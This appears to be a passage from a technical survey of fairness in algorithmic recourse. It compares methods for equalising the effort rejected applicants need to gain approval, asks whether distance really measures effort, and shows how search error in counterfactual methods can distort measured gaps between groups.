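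### Retraining the classifier

Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, tried to remove gaps by changing how the classifier learns. A support vector machine normally balances two aims, a wide margin between the classes and few errors. They added the difference between the groups' average distances:

$$\min_{w,b,\epsilon}\;\tfrac12\|w\|^2+\nu\sum_i\epsilon_i+\lambda\,\big|\bar r_1-\bar r_2\big|$$

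The first term widens the margin and the second penalises errors. $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_2$ are the average distances from the decision boundary for rejected people in each group, and a larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to closing the gap between these averages. Moving the boundary changes who is rejected, so the method alternates between retraining the classifier and updating the list of rejected people.

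The table shows how much the gap shrank on the training data and on new data.

| Dataset | Straight boundary, training / new | Curved boundary, training / new |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 80% / 0% | 91% / 23% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 52% / 29% | 51% / 50% |
| COMPAS | 84% / 16% | 99% / 23% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 90% / 9% | 100% / 55% |

Improving fairness reduced accuracy by at most 1 per cent. But much of the improvement did not carry over to people outside the training data, so a bank that measured the gap only on that data would greatly underestimate it.

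For other types of classifier, Gupta and colleagues estimated each rejected person's distance with a simple local model, then retrained the classifier with new weights. Each rejected person's weight is the smallest distance among the rejected divided by that person's distance. If the smallest distance is 0.1, someone at 0.4 counts a quarter as much as someone at 0.1. Training then penalises the classifier less for accepting the more distant person, so the boundary can move towards them. This reduced the gap on new data by 14 to 100 per cent. Accuracy usually fell by no more than 2 per cent, but it fell by about 7 per cent on two datasets.

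Unfortunately, because distant applicants get a lower weight, training does less to correct the rejection of those who would have repaid.

Retraining also changes the advice. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) simulated Gupta and colleagues' method over time. In one run, applicants initially had to raise one feature to get approved. Fifteen rounds later, they had to lower both features, so anyone who had followed the early advice had moved the wrong way.

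### Changing only the explanations

Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Explain it in the Same Way!*, left the classifier as it was and changed the search for counterfactuals. Their method first calculates the usual distances and identifies the group with the higher average. For each new person, it picks one of that group's distances at random, $z$, and solves

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')+C_0\,\ell\big(f(x'),y'\big)+C_1\max\big(0,\,z-d(x,x')\big)$$

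The second term penalises a counterfactual that doesn't get the desired outcome $y'$. The last term penalises one closer than $z$, so people in the better-off group tend to get more demanding advice than they need. The paper's text describes this term as a penalty for being further than $z$, but the formula and the results fit the opposite. The method works on any classifier without retraining.

The clearest gaps were in a dataset on crime in American communities, with race as the protected attribute. The table shows the median distances, which include cases that already had the favourable outcome.

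| Data and classifier | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Crime, logistic regression | 1.75 and 1.20 | 2.06 and 1.91 |
| Crime, naive Bayes | 7.06 and 5.47 | 7.21 and 8.16 |
| Credit, logistic regression | 0.96 and 0.97 | 1.62 and 1.65 |

In the first row, the gap fell from 0.55 to 0.15, but the advice became more demanding for both groups, by 59 per cent for the better-off group and 18 per cent for the other. In the second row, the gap shrank but changed direction. The credit data had almost no gap to close, but the method still raised the distances by about 70 per cent.

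### Reducing the worst burden

Barrainkua and colleagues object to judging a method by the gap alone, because a gap can close when the better-off group becomes worse off. They suggest looking at the group with the highest social burden, their measure of the cost to qualified people whom the classifier rejects. An improvement should lower that group's burden.

Their training method, MISOB, starts from an ordinary classifier and finds a counterfactual for each qualified person it rejects. It then retrains the classifier with the weights

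$$\text{weight}_i=1+\alpha N\,\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}$$

where $N$ is the number of people in the training data and $b_i$ is the distance for person $i$, or zero if that person is unqualified or already approved. With 1,000 people and $\alpha=0.3$, someone who accounts for 1 per cent of the total distance gets a weight of 4. Gupta and colleagues reduce the weights of distant rejected people, while MISOB increases them, but only for people whom the classifier should have approved. A higher weight pushes the classifier to correct these mistakes.

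The formula doesn't include group membership, so a company can use MISOB without collecting data on race or sex for training. For the same reason, the method doesn't directly minimise the worst-off group's burden. It concentrates on the individuals with the highest burdens, so experiments are needed to show whether the worst-off group benefits.

In the Adult data, with the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues, the higher of the two sexes' social burdens fell from 1.29 to 0.79, and accuracy rose slightly, from 81 to 82 per cent. The gap in burden grew from 0.04 to 0.21 because the other sex's burden fell even more. An audit based only on the gap would show a worse result, although both groups were better off. The gap in approval rates also grew, from 7 to 17 percentage points, which could matter a great deal to a regulator. Values of $\alpha$ above 0.5 could reduce accuracy.

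### Individual and group fairness together

Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, returned to changing the explanations, but with coverage as the aim. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a score called the reward. The program builds a list of up to five changes that everyone can choose from. At each step it adjusts one feature in one of the changes. The basic reward is

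$$R=C_0\,\frac{s_1+s_2}{2}+C_1 n-C_2\,|s_1-s_2|-C_3\,d$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the shares of each group that could get approved with the list, $n$ is the number of changes that are of any use, $d$ is the average Gower distance, and the constants $C$ are weights. A second reward favours equal numbers of widely effective changes for both groups. On data about Alzheimer's disease, with women and men as the groups, the different aims gave the following coverage.

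| Aim | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person picks the best change for them | 87% | 83% |
| One change for everyone | 76% | 79% |
| Equal numbers of widely effective changes | 61.6% | 61.1% |
| Individual choice and equal numbers together | 85% | 86% |

Combining the aims worked almost as well as individual choice alone. On the Adult data, coverage was at least 97 per cent for every aim, so those results provide little evidence about the trade-off.

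The claim to individual fairness is weaker. Ezzeddine and colleagues define it as giving similar people similar explanations, but they optimise the share of people who can find a change that works. A list of five shared changes will often give similar people the same advice, but this measure would not show when it doesn't.

They also recognised that fair explanations could make an unfair classifier look fair, which critics call fairwashing. To guard against this, they first trained the classifiers to approve each group at similar rates, allowing differences of up to 10 percentage points. This rules out the most obvious unfairness in the decisions, but equal approval rates do not make the distances equal, as van Rosmalen and colleagues showed with invented data.

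### Equal explanations or an equal boundary

Gupta and colleagues had considered equalising the explanations in 2019 and rejected the idea. Suppose rejected men need £5,000 more income to get approved and rejected women need £10,000. If the bank tells both to earn £10,000 more, the explanations are equal, but the bank still approves a man who earns only £5,000 more, so men who find this out keep their advantage. Gupta and colleagues concluded that only moving the decision boundary can equalise recourse. They answered the objection that this lowers the standard for disadvantaged people by saying that the standard may have been wrong to begin with.

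This is a strong argument against Artelt and Hammer's method, which withholds useful information from one group without helping the other. It applies less to a shared list of changes. If the program finds a change that works for many women and that an ordinary search would have missed, those women benefit even though the boundary does not move.

The reasons for leaving the classifier alone are mainly practical. Someone who supplies explanations for another company's model can't retrain it, and even the company may find retraining expensive. Gupta and colleagues' added term also requires data on group membership, which a lender may not have. Moving the boundary also doesn't guarantee that the right people benefit. Because the added term depends only on the difference between the groups, training can satisfy it by pushing the better-off group further from approval, just as Artelt and Hammer's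 explanations do. MISOB is designed to avoid this, but it requires data on who was qualified, which a lender rarely gets for the people it rejected.

Equalised explanations also hide the gap from an outside auditor who calculates burden from the explanations the bank sends out, because women and men both appear to need £10,000. With black-box access, the auditor can submit a rejected man's application with £5,000 added to his income, and the approval will show that the increase given in his explanation was twice what he needed.

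## Whether distance measures a person's effort, from 2020

If rejected men need £5,000 more income and rejected women need £10,000 more, the women's burden is twice as high. Burden is an average of distances between records, so treating it as a measure of hardship assumes that an extra £1,000 of income is equally hard for everyone to earn, and that the distance formula weighs changes in income fairly against changes in other features. One applicant might earn £10,000 more by accepting a promotion, while another needs two years of evening classes to earn £5,000 more.

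Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identified four assumptions behind this kind of advice:

- a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do;
- the training data are enough to put different features on a common scale;
- the features matter only for this decision;
- the model stays the same, rewards every further step in the recommended direction, and answers only yes or no.

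They were writing about explanations for individuals, but an audit that averages the same distances relies on much the same assumptions. Even the last assumption matters, because lenders also set interest rates. Two groups can be equally far from getting a loan while one is much further from a loan it can afford.

### Dollars of income against years in a job

A distance formula needs an exchange rate between features, and usually takes it from the spread of the data. Barocas and colleagues point out that one lender's data might make $5,000 of income equal to one year in a job, while a competitor's might make $10,000 equal to one year. Both rates reflect how much incomes and job tenures vary among past applicants, which has little to do with how hard it is to get a raise.

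Suppose two rejected applicants, one from group A and one from group B, each have two ways to get approved. The table gives the distances in years.

| Applicant and change | $5,000 counts as a year | $10,000 counts as a year |
|---|---|---|
| A: earn $12,000 more | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| A: stay 2 more years | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B: earn $20,000 more | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| B: stay 1.5 more years | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both columns use the same classifier and applicants. At the first rate, A's nearest counterfactual is to stay two more years, which gives A the higher burden, 2.0 against 1.5. At the second rate, it is to earn $12,000 more, which gives A the lower burden, 1.2 against 1.5.

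A reversal like this can't happen with a linear classifier if everyone is free to change every feature by any amount. The smallest absolute distance is then

$$d=\frac{\text{shortfall}}{\max_k |w_k|\,s_k}$$

where the shortfall is the number of points the applicant lacks, $w_k$ is the classifier's weight for feature $k$, and $s_k$ is the amount of that feature that counts as a distance of 1. New units change the denominator, but it is the same for every applicant, so the ratio between the groups' burdens stays the same. This protection disappears when the classifier is a tree or a neural network, or when some people can't change the feature that would help most.

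Barocas and colleagues argue that the scale should be based on the money, time or effort a change requires, not on the data. But these requirements differ between people and depend on the rest of their lives. Someone who wants to move to a job with better health insurance has to forgo that insurance while they stay in their current job to build up tenure. A higher income, however, is useful for much more than getting a loan.

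### Changing a record and acting in the world

Nobody can edit their own record one feature at a time. People change jobs, work longer hours or sell a car, and each of these actions may alter several features. In 2020, Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera proposed searching for the cheapest action instead of the nearest record, an approach known as causal recourse:

$$\min_a\;\text{cost}(a)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x_a)=1$$

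Here $a$ is an action, and $x_a$ is the person's record after the action and its consequences. Predicting those consequences requires a causal model.

Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income and savings add up to at least 50, in thousands of pounds. An applicant earns 30 and has savings of 10. As in the earlier examples, income changes are divided by 100 and savings changes by 50. The nearest counterfactual raises income to 40 and leaves savings alone, at a distance of 0.10. But this applicant saves a quarter of any extra pay, so a new job that pays 38 would also lift savings to 12 within a year, bringing the total to 50. The distance to that record is 0.08 + 0.04, or 0.12, because the formula counts both changes. It therefore ranks the new job as the larger change, although the job requires a pay rise of 8 rather than 10.

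Side effects can also make approval harder. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a lender considers income and length of employment. Suppose it requires income plus twice the years in the current job to reach 40. An applicant who earns 30 after three years has a total of 36, so the counterfactual is an income of 34. If they take a new job at 34, their years go back to zero and the total falls to 34, so the lender rejects them again. The counterfactual is too low for a new job, where they would need 40, and too high if they wait a year for a raise in their current job, when 32 would be enough.

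Wachter and colleagues had foreseen part of the problem in 2017, when they suggested calculating changes in income together with changes of career, though their own search did not do this.

### Fair recourse in a causal model

Gupta and colleagues had tried to equalise the groups' average distances from the decision boundary. In contrast, von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed two criteria that take the downstream effects of actions into account. Let $r(x)$ be the cost of the cheapest action that gets person $x$ approved. Recourse is fair at the group level if this cost has the same average among the rejected members of each group:

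$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\mid A=a,\,f(x)=0\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\mid A=a',\,f(x)=0\big]$$

It is fair at the individual level if the cost for each person is what it would have been had they belonged to the other group:

$$r(x)=r(x_{A\leftarrow a'})$$

As in the test of counterfactual fairness, the causal model recalculates everything that depends on the group. The group criterion can hold while the individual one fails, because advantages for some members can cancel out disadvantages for others.

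A classifier can be counterfactually fair and still fail the individual criterion. Suppose the applicants own small businesses, and members of group B tend to inherit businesses twice as large as those in group A. An owner whose skill leads to a loss of £2,000 in group A would lose £4,000 in group B. A lender approves every business that does not make a loss. Switching an owner's group doubles or halves the profit or loss but never turns one into the other, so the decision stays the same and the lender is counterfactually fair. But to be approved, the owner would have to improve the result by £2,000 in group A and £4,000 in group B.

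A causal model predicts the consequences of an action, but the auditor still has to decide how hard the action is, and the verdict depends on that decision. If each £1,000 is twice as easy to find in a business twice the size, the effort is the same in both groups.

*Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler, 2022) also replaces distance with the cost of actions. It calculates the lowest cost at which each member of a protected group could reverse the decision, then averages these costs across the group. The measure allows several features to change, includes limits on what is feasible, and uses the relative costs of different actions. The paper tests it on synthetic data and German credit records.

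### When nobody knows the causal model

Few auditors have a causal model. According to Barrainkua and colleagues, von Kügelgen and colleagues' method for making recourse fairer needs a full set of causal equations, which more data won't necessarily supply. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that observational data cannot establish whether explanations are fair without causal assumptions. In the savings example, people with high incomes may have large savings because they put money aside each month, or because rich parents paid for both their education and their first deposit. The records could look the same in either case, but a better job would increase an applicant's savings only in the first.

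Karimi, von Kügelgen and others also developed a method that works when researchers know which features affect which others but not by how much. It uses many equations that fit the data to search for an action that takes little effort and is likely to succeed.

An auditor comparing groups may need to know even less. If applicants save a share $k$ of their extra pay, someone who is 10 short needs a pay rise of $10/(1+k)$, which is 10 if they save nothing and 6.7 if they save half. Suppose rejected members of group A are 10 short and those of group B are 9 short. If both groups save the same share, A needs the larger rise, whatever that share is. But if A's members save a quarter and B's save nothing because they pay higher rents, A needs a rise of 8 and B needs 9, so B is worse off. The auditor therefore has to find out whether the share differs between the groups, but doesn't need its exact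 value.

### The same advice in different circumstances

The same advice can require very different amounts of effort from two people. Barrainkua and colleagues give the example of telling every rejected student to retake a standardised test. Retaking it takes little effort for a student whose family can pay for tutoring and several attempts, but a lot for one who can't afford them or has no time to prepare. A distance formula assigns both students the same burden.

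In *How Much Effort Is Enough?*, Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2025) approach the problem through substantive equality of opportunity, the view that people should not lose out because of circumstances they did not choose. They draw on the economist John Roemer, who held that a person's effort should be compared only with the effort of others in the same circumstances. An earlier version of their work, *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*, describes a simulation of how unequal starting points affect people who apply repeatedly.

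The simulation begins with 1,000 applicants. In each of 20 rounds, the 100 with the highest scores get places and leave, 100 new applicants arrive, and rejected applicants try to raise their scores. The strongest applicants are equally good in both groups, but the weaker ones in the disadvantaged group start up to three standard deviations lower. The selection satisfies demographic parity throughout.

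Bell and colleagues compare people who were first rejected and later succeeded. Their first measure divides the disadvantaged group's average effort by the advantaged group's. The second is the number of extra rounds that the disadvantaged group needed. When both groups improve at the same rate, the effort ratio is 1.00 if they start equal, and 1.21, 1.43 and 1.64 if the starting gap is one, two and three standard deviations. The next table shows results for the widest gap, averaged over 100 runs. "Shared places" refers to a remedy that gives each group places in proportion to its size and selects the best applicants within each.

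| Which group improves faster | Effort ratio, normal / shared places | Extra rounds, normal / shared places |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.64 / 1.21 | 1.57 / 0.04 |
| Advantaged, twice as fast | 1.43 / 0.98 | 2.53 / −0.03 |
| Disadvantaged, twice as fast | 1.61 / 1.67 | −0.17 / −0.05 |

In the last row, members of the disadvantaged group improve twice as fast but succeed only slightly sooner than the others. Part of the reason is that the threshold moves, since applicants who need several attempts face new competitors in each round. A fixed distance would not capture this.

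Sharing out the places nearly eliminates the difference in waiting time. It brings the effort ratio closer to 1 in the first two rows but makes it slightly worse in the third. Bell and colleagues also tried retraining the classifier on data that included counterfactuals for rejected people. In the first case, retraining lowered the effort ratio to 1.24 but increased the extra waiting time from 1.57 to 2.48 rounds. Using both remedies together lowered the ratio to 1.06.

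The simulation defines effort as the improvement in a person's score, which is another distance. In the second row, the disadvantaged group improves more slowly and waits longest, yet its effort ratio is better than in the first row. If its members improve slowly because they study after a night shift, each point takes them more work, but the measure counts their slow progress as less effort. The simulation shows how a gap in starting points leads to extra attempts, but not how hard those attempts are.

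People may also care about how someone reached their current position. In *Effort-aware Fairness* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025), people judging whether a decision was fair gave more weight to how a feature had changed over time than to its aggregate value. An applicant who has cut a debt from £20,000 to £10,000 might therefore seem to deserve a loan more than one whose debt has grown from £5,000 to £10,000, even though both are the same distance from approval if their records are otherwise the same.

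### What people choose

There is little evidence from people who have acted on such advice. When Bell and colleagues wrote the 2024 version of their paper, they knew of no public dataset on real recourse. They also doubted that banks actually gave recourse to loan applicants, which is the standard example in research papers. Most of the evidence therefore comes from people who imagine that a lender has rejected them.

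Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether people prefer the nearest counterfactual. In a pilot study, 20 online workers each saw 20 rejected loan applications with two possible changes, one nearer by plain distance and the other nearer under weights the researchers had chosen to reflect difficulty. Participants preferred the change nearer by plain distance in about 64 per cent of cases, so the weеighted distance predicted their preferences less accurately than plain distance or chance.

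The participants' explanations suggest why. One ranked improving a credit score as the second-easiest of five changes, behind borrowing less, while another ranked it as the hardest, so a single set of weights can't fit both.

In the main study, 41 people each took part in two interviews of about an hour. In the first, they chose between pairs of changes in 25 scenarios, and Choudhury and colleagues used the choices to estimate each person's weights. In the second, participants faced 15 new scenarios and chose between the change that was nearer under their own weights and the one that was nearer by plain distance. They chose the personalised option 80 per cent of the time, and only two people preferred plain distance in most scenarios.

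These percentages don't show how often plain distance gives bad advice in general, because the researchers selected pairs on which the two measures disagreed. They also recruited participants for the main study largely through a university's mailing lists and personal contacts. Still, the study is the most direct evidence that people see some changes as harder than others in ways a common formula misses.

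The interviews also showed that effort doesn't grow steadily with distance. One participant would not consider any change that required a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Another thought that a raise of more than 20 per cent would require a new job. For that participant, a 21 per cent raise would take much more effort than a 19 per cent raise, although the distances are almost the same. Choudhury and colleagues built a model from such limits and the personal weights. It first rules out unacceptable changes and then picks the easiest of the rest. The model predicted 27 of 32 choices (84 per cent) correctly, but the sample is small and comes from the same interviews that inspired the model.

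In an earlier and larger study, *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima recruited 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. Each submitted a profile with their own data, received a rejection, and rated five sets of changes: one with the fewest changes, one with the smallest distance and three picked at random. People's acceptance of the advice did not correlate with its distance. They were most willing to act on it at the smallest distance, but their willingness did not vary among larger distances.

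If stated willingness reflects effort, this is evidence against using burden to measure effort, since burden counts a distance of 8 as twice as bad as a distance of 4. But the advice itself may have put people off. Each set of changes came from the profile of a real person who earned a third more, and could include moving to Tokyo, reaching a higher position or using LinkedIn. Someone who sees no connection between LinkedIn and a car loan may reject the advice even if it is easy to follow.

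Language models seem to respond to distance more consistently. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) adapted the Japanese study to German credit data and asked 14 models to rate their willingness to carry out 200 plans for 39 rejected applicants. Every model tended to rate nearer changes higher. The rank correlation between closeness and willingness ranged from 0.15 to 0.76 and averaged 0.51, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The test did not compare these ratings with people's ratings of the same plans. An auditor who replaced human participants with language models could end up confirming the assumption that distance measures effort. The paper also describes the Japanese result as a moderate correlation between distance and willingness to act, which is more favourable to distance than the original summary.

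In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. Seven standard measures, including distance and the number of changed features, correlated only weakly with the ratings, and combining more of them did not reliably improve predictions. With at most 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations. It also provides little evidence about burden, because participants judged the quality of the explanations, and the mushroom examples involve changes, such as a different odour, that a person cannot make.

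### Finding costs that an audit can use

An auditor can ask people which changes they find harder. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, propose inferring a cost for each feature from such comparisons, which avoids asking people to put a number on every change. As in AReS, the difficulty scores $\beta$ come from the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(i\text{ harder than }j)=\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}$$

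Choudhury and colleagues used the same model to estimate each participant's weights. In *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) found that methods based on that model performed best among popular ways of setting costs, but only when language models supplied additional comparisons.

The scores work better for choosing one person's advice than for measuring burden. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 0.1 and 1.2 predict the same choices as scores of 1.1 and 2.2. In both cases, three out of four people would find the second feature harder to change. But when the scores are used as weights, the first pair makes the second feature count 12 times as much as the first feature, and the second pair makes it count only twice as much. Each person also compares only their own options, so if two people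 both find a raise harder than paying off a debt, we can't tell from their answers which of them would struggle more to get the raise.

To compare groups, an auditor needs a unit that means the same for everyone, such as months or money. The auditor could ask people from each group how long it would take them to earn $5,000 more or pay off a given debt, and check the answers against records of how quickly people in similar jobs have done so. Months are an imperfect measure, since six months of exhausting overtime are harder than six months of waiting. Surveying a sample also limits intrusion into people's lives. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender would have to learn about every applicant's health, family and plans to tailor its advice to each of them, and that it could rate the difficulty of each change to suit itself.

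The auditor can then recalculate the burdens with several distances, such as one scaled by the median absolute deviation, one based on percentiles, and one in months. A new search for each distance is best, because the nearest counterfactual may change. The auditor can instead save all the approved candidates from the first search and rank them again, which needs no further queries but may miss records that are closer under the new distance.

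It is also useful to report the exchange rate at which the result changes. In the example of the two applicants, the burdens are equal when a year in the job counts as $8,000 of income. Applicant A is worse off if people find it easier to wait a year than to earn $8,000 more, and applicant B is worse off if they find it harder. A survey can establish which they find easier much more readily than it can produce a complete set of weights.

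Some results do not depend on the rate. If B had needed only $10,000 more or 1.5 more years, A would have needed more of both and been worse off at every rate applied to both of them. The auditor could report this without choosing a scale, but would still have to check whether B finds each extra dollar or year harder to obtain.

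## Whether a gap comes from the classifier or from the search, from 2021

Even with a good measure of effort, an auditor depends on the search to find the change that requires the least effort. The smallest distance to approval depends only on the classifier, the person's data and the rules about which changes count. A genetic algorithm returns the nearest approved record it found, which may be further away than the smallest distance. If the search gets closer to the smallest distance for men than for women, the audit will report a gap that the classifier did not cause.

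### How search error enters the gap

Let $d_i$ be the smallest possible distance for person $i$ and $e_i$ the search error. The search then reports

$$\hat d_i=d_i+e_i,\qquad e_i\ge 0$$

The error cannot be negative, because no valid and permitted record is nearer than the nearest one. Averaging over each group and subtracting gives

$$\hat B_B-\hat B_A=(B_B-B_A)+(\bar e_B-\bar e_A)$$

where $\hat B$ is a group's measured burden, $B$ its true burden and $\bar e$ its average search error. The measured gap is the true gap plus the difference in search error.

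Suppose the true burden is 0.10 in both groups, but the search overshoots by 10 per cent for group A and by 40 per cent for group B. The measured burdens are then 0.11 and 0.14. With 50 people per group and the standard deviation of 0.05 assumed earlier, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.01 to 0.05. The auditor can rightly conclude that the gap is not due to chance, but it comes from the search rather than the classifier.

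Unequal errors can also reverse a real gap. If group A's true burden were 0.12 and group B's 0.10, the same overshoots would give 0.132 and 0.14, so group B would seem worse off.

Even an error of the same percentage for both groups distorts the difference between their burdens. If the search overshoots by 40 per cent for everyone, true burdens of 0.10 for group A and 0.20 for group B become 0.14 and 0.28. The gap grows from 0.10 to 0.14, although group B's burden is still twice group A's. When errors are roughly proportional to distance, the ratio of the burdens is more reliable than the difference.

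### How large the errors are

Measuring search error requires knowing the distance to the nearest counterfactual. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) made this practical for ensembles of decision trees, such as random forests, with an integer programme that finds the nearest counterfactual within seconds. Parmentier and Vidal objected that the usual approximate searches are sensitive to their starting conditions and do not guarantee quality.

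In their work on counterfactual maps, Khouna and colleagues compared several approximate methods with exact answers, using forests of 100 trees and 1,000 cases per forest. The table shows the average distance each method found, divided by the smallest possible distance.

| Data | LIRE | EECE | DiCE, without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| FICO credit | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
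| Breast cancer | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Diabetes | 2.4 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Seeds | 3.4 | 2.3 | 4.8 |

LIRE searches only the regions of the forest that contain training data. EECE starts from the branches of individual trees and also tries LIRE's regions. On the credit data, all three methods overshot by about 30 per cent on average, but DiCE's average excludes the 17 per cent of cases for which it found no answer.

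Errors of this size could easily produce the gap in the example above. But none of the three methods is a genetic algorithm. The table also averages over everyone, so it does not show whether one group gets worse answers than another. Khouna and colleagues warn that uneven quality could create or amplify unfairness, but they do not measure quality by group.

Search error can also distort a comparison of two classifiers. On the diabetes data, LIRE's ratio rose from 2.48 to 2.78 when tree depth increased from eight levels to 12, while EECE's stayed at 1.10. An auditor using LIRE would see the average distance rise by 12 per cent even if the smallest distances had not changed.

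### Why small groups may get worse answers

If an audit freezes the protected attribute, a look-up of existing records, as in the What-If Tool, can return only approved people from the same group. Suppose a single feature decides approval, and a group's $n$ approved members are spread uniformly at random over a range of 1 above the threshold. The lowest of them is on average $1/(n+1)$ above it. The look-up therefore overshoots by an average of 0.01 for a group with 99 approved members and 0.10 for a group with nine, although both groups face the same threshold.

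When $k$ features matter, the distance to the nearest of $n$ records is roughly proportional to $n^{-1/k}$. With five features, the nearest approved record is about 1.6 times as far away in a group with a tenth as many approved members.

NICE has a milder form of this problem because it copies values from one such person. CERTIFAI does not need existing people, but it has to find approved records by random sampling. If the classifier approves 1 in 100 random records with one group's frozen traits and 1 in 1,000 with another's, the same number of draws gives the second group a tenth as many starting candidates.

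Searches that start from the rejected person, such as MOC and GeCo, depend less on how many approved people a group has. GeCo still draws its new values from the data and is more likely to choose common ones, so it may miss a value that mainly helps people in unusual circumstances. Any search with a fixed number of generations may also do worse for people who need many changes. The group with the higher true burden would then also have the larger error, and the audit would exaggerate a real gap.

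### Three searches on the same classifiers

Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, provide the most direct evidence that the choice of search affects the gap. They used the German, Taiwanese, Give Me Some Credit, FICO and Adult datasets. Depending on the dataset, they compared people by sex, by sex and marital status, by age, or by length of credit history, and called one group in each pair "unprivileged".

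On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a gradient boosting model, which builds its trees in sequence. They explained rejections with the What-If look-up, NICE and MOC. MOC returns many candidates, so they kept the one with the smallest Gower distance. They sampled up to 50 rejected people from each group, which gave 3,357 counterfactuals. All were valid, so missing answers did not distort the comparison.

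Cavus and Yardimci measured three things for each counterfactual: its distance, the number of changed features, and the decision margin, which is how far its score exceeds the threshold. They defined the gap in each measure $M$ as

$$B_M=\max\big(0,\;\bar M_{\text{unprivileged}}-\bar M_{\text{privileged}}\big)$$

so any difference in favour of the unprivileged group counts as zero. To test whether a choice of method mattered, they used the Friedman test, which ranks the options within each dataset and checks whether some consistently rank higher. The table gives the p-values. A p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if the choice made no difference.

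| Gap in | Between models | Between searches | Between fairness methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.058 | 0.0136 | 0.0016 |
| Features changed | 0.836 | 0.0739 | 0.706 |
| Decision margin | 0.289 | 0.0039 | 0.580 |

MOC's gaps in distance and in the number of changed features were close to zero on all five datasets, while the What-If look-up had significantly larger gaps. Cavus and Yardimci concluded that unequal recourse depends mainly on the search, not the type of model.

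The evidence about models is weaker than this suggests. A p-value of 0.058, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, does not show that the models were equal. In the Taiwanese data, the unprivileged group had to change 0.78 more features than the other group under logistic regression, but only 0.15 more under gradient boosting.

The p-values for the searches may also be too low. With three searches and five datasets, the Friedman statistic cannot exceed 10, but the paper gives 11.09 for the decision margin. Cavus and Yardimci must therefore have ranked the searches more than once per dataset, perhaps separately for each model. Rankings from the same records are not independent, and treating them as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

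### What the zero floor does to small samples

The samples were small, especially in the German data, where the test set contained only 14 rejected people from the unprivileged group and 22 from the other. Full samples from the other four datasets would have given 3,600 counterfactuals, more than the total for all five, so at least one of those four datasets must also have had less than a full sample.

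Setting negative gaps to zero makes small samples more misleading. If the true gap is zero, chance pushes the measured gap up about as often as down, so the errors should cancel out on average. Setting negative gaps to zero leaves only the positive errors, which makes the average reported gap about 0.4 standard errors if the errors are normally distributed.

If the standard deviation is 0.05, the standard error is 0.01 for 50 people per group and 0.017 for the German samples. With the floor, these errors would produce average gaps of 0.004 and 0.007 even if the true gap were zero. Cavus and Yardimci report an average distance gap of 0.0076 for their ordinary classifiers. Chance could explain much of that gap, but they don't publish the standard deviations, so this calculation is only an illustration.

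The floor also makes MOC's results harder to interpret. A gap of zero may mean that the groups were equal, or that the privileged group had to make much larger changes. A search that finds shorter and less varied distances will also produce smaller gaps by chance, even if it treats the two groups no more equally than other searches do.

### Whether evolutionary search is fairer

Cavus and Yardimci call MOC the most equitable of the three methods. This could be right for people who receive the explanations. If the What-If look-up produces larger changes than necessary for women but accurate advice for men, the women are worse off, and a better search would help them.

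All three searches explained the same classifiers, so the smallest possible distance for any given person was the same. Any differences between the searches' distance gaps therefore come from errors in the searches, not from the classifiers. When Dandl and colleagues benchmarked the same three methods, MOC's distances were the shortest on average. If this also holds for the five credit and income datasets, MOC's small gap may be closest to the true gap, and much of the What-If gap may come from its look-up.

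This would also fit Cavus and Yardimci's explanation that MOC does not depend on how many training records a group has. MOC does depend on the records a little, because one of its four objectives is closeness to a real record. In the Adult data, their unmodified classifiers gave women the favourable prediction about a third as often as men, so a look-up had far fewer approved women than men to choose from.

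The comparison was uneven, however, because Cavus and Yardimci set NICE to change as few features as possible, which can lengthen the distance, but chose MOC's answer for its short distance. A small gap also doesn't prove that MOC's errors were small, because larger errors for the privileged group could have hidden a real gap. Kinjo, whose method uses the same genetic algorithm as MOC, acknowledges that it is not guaranteed to find the best solutions.

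For the random forests, exact solvers could determine whether the gap comes from the classifier or the search by finding the smallest possible distances. If those distances show no gap, the look-up created it. If they show a gap, MOC's near-zero result is misleading. A quicker test, which needs no further queries, is to recalculate the gap using the shortest of the three distances for each person.

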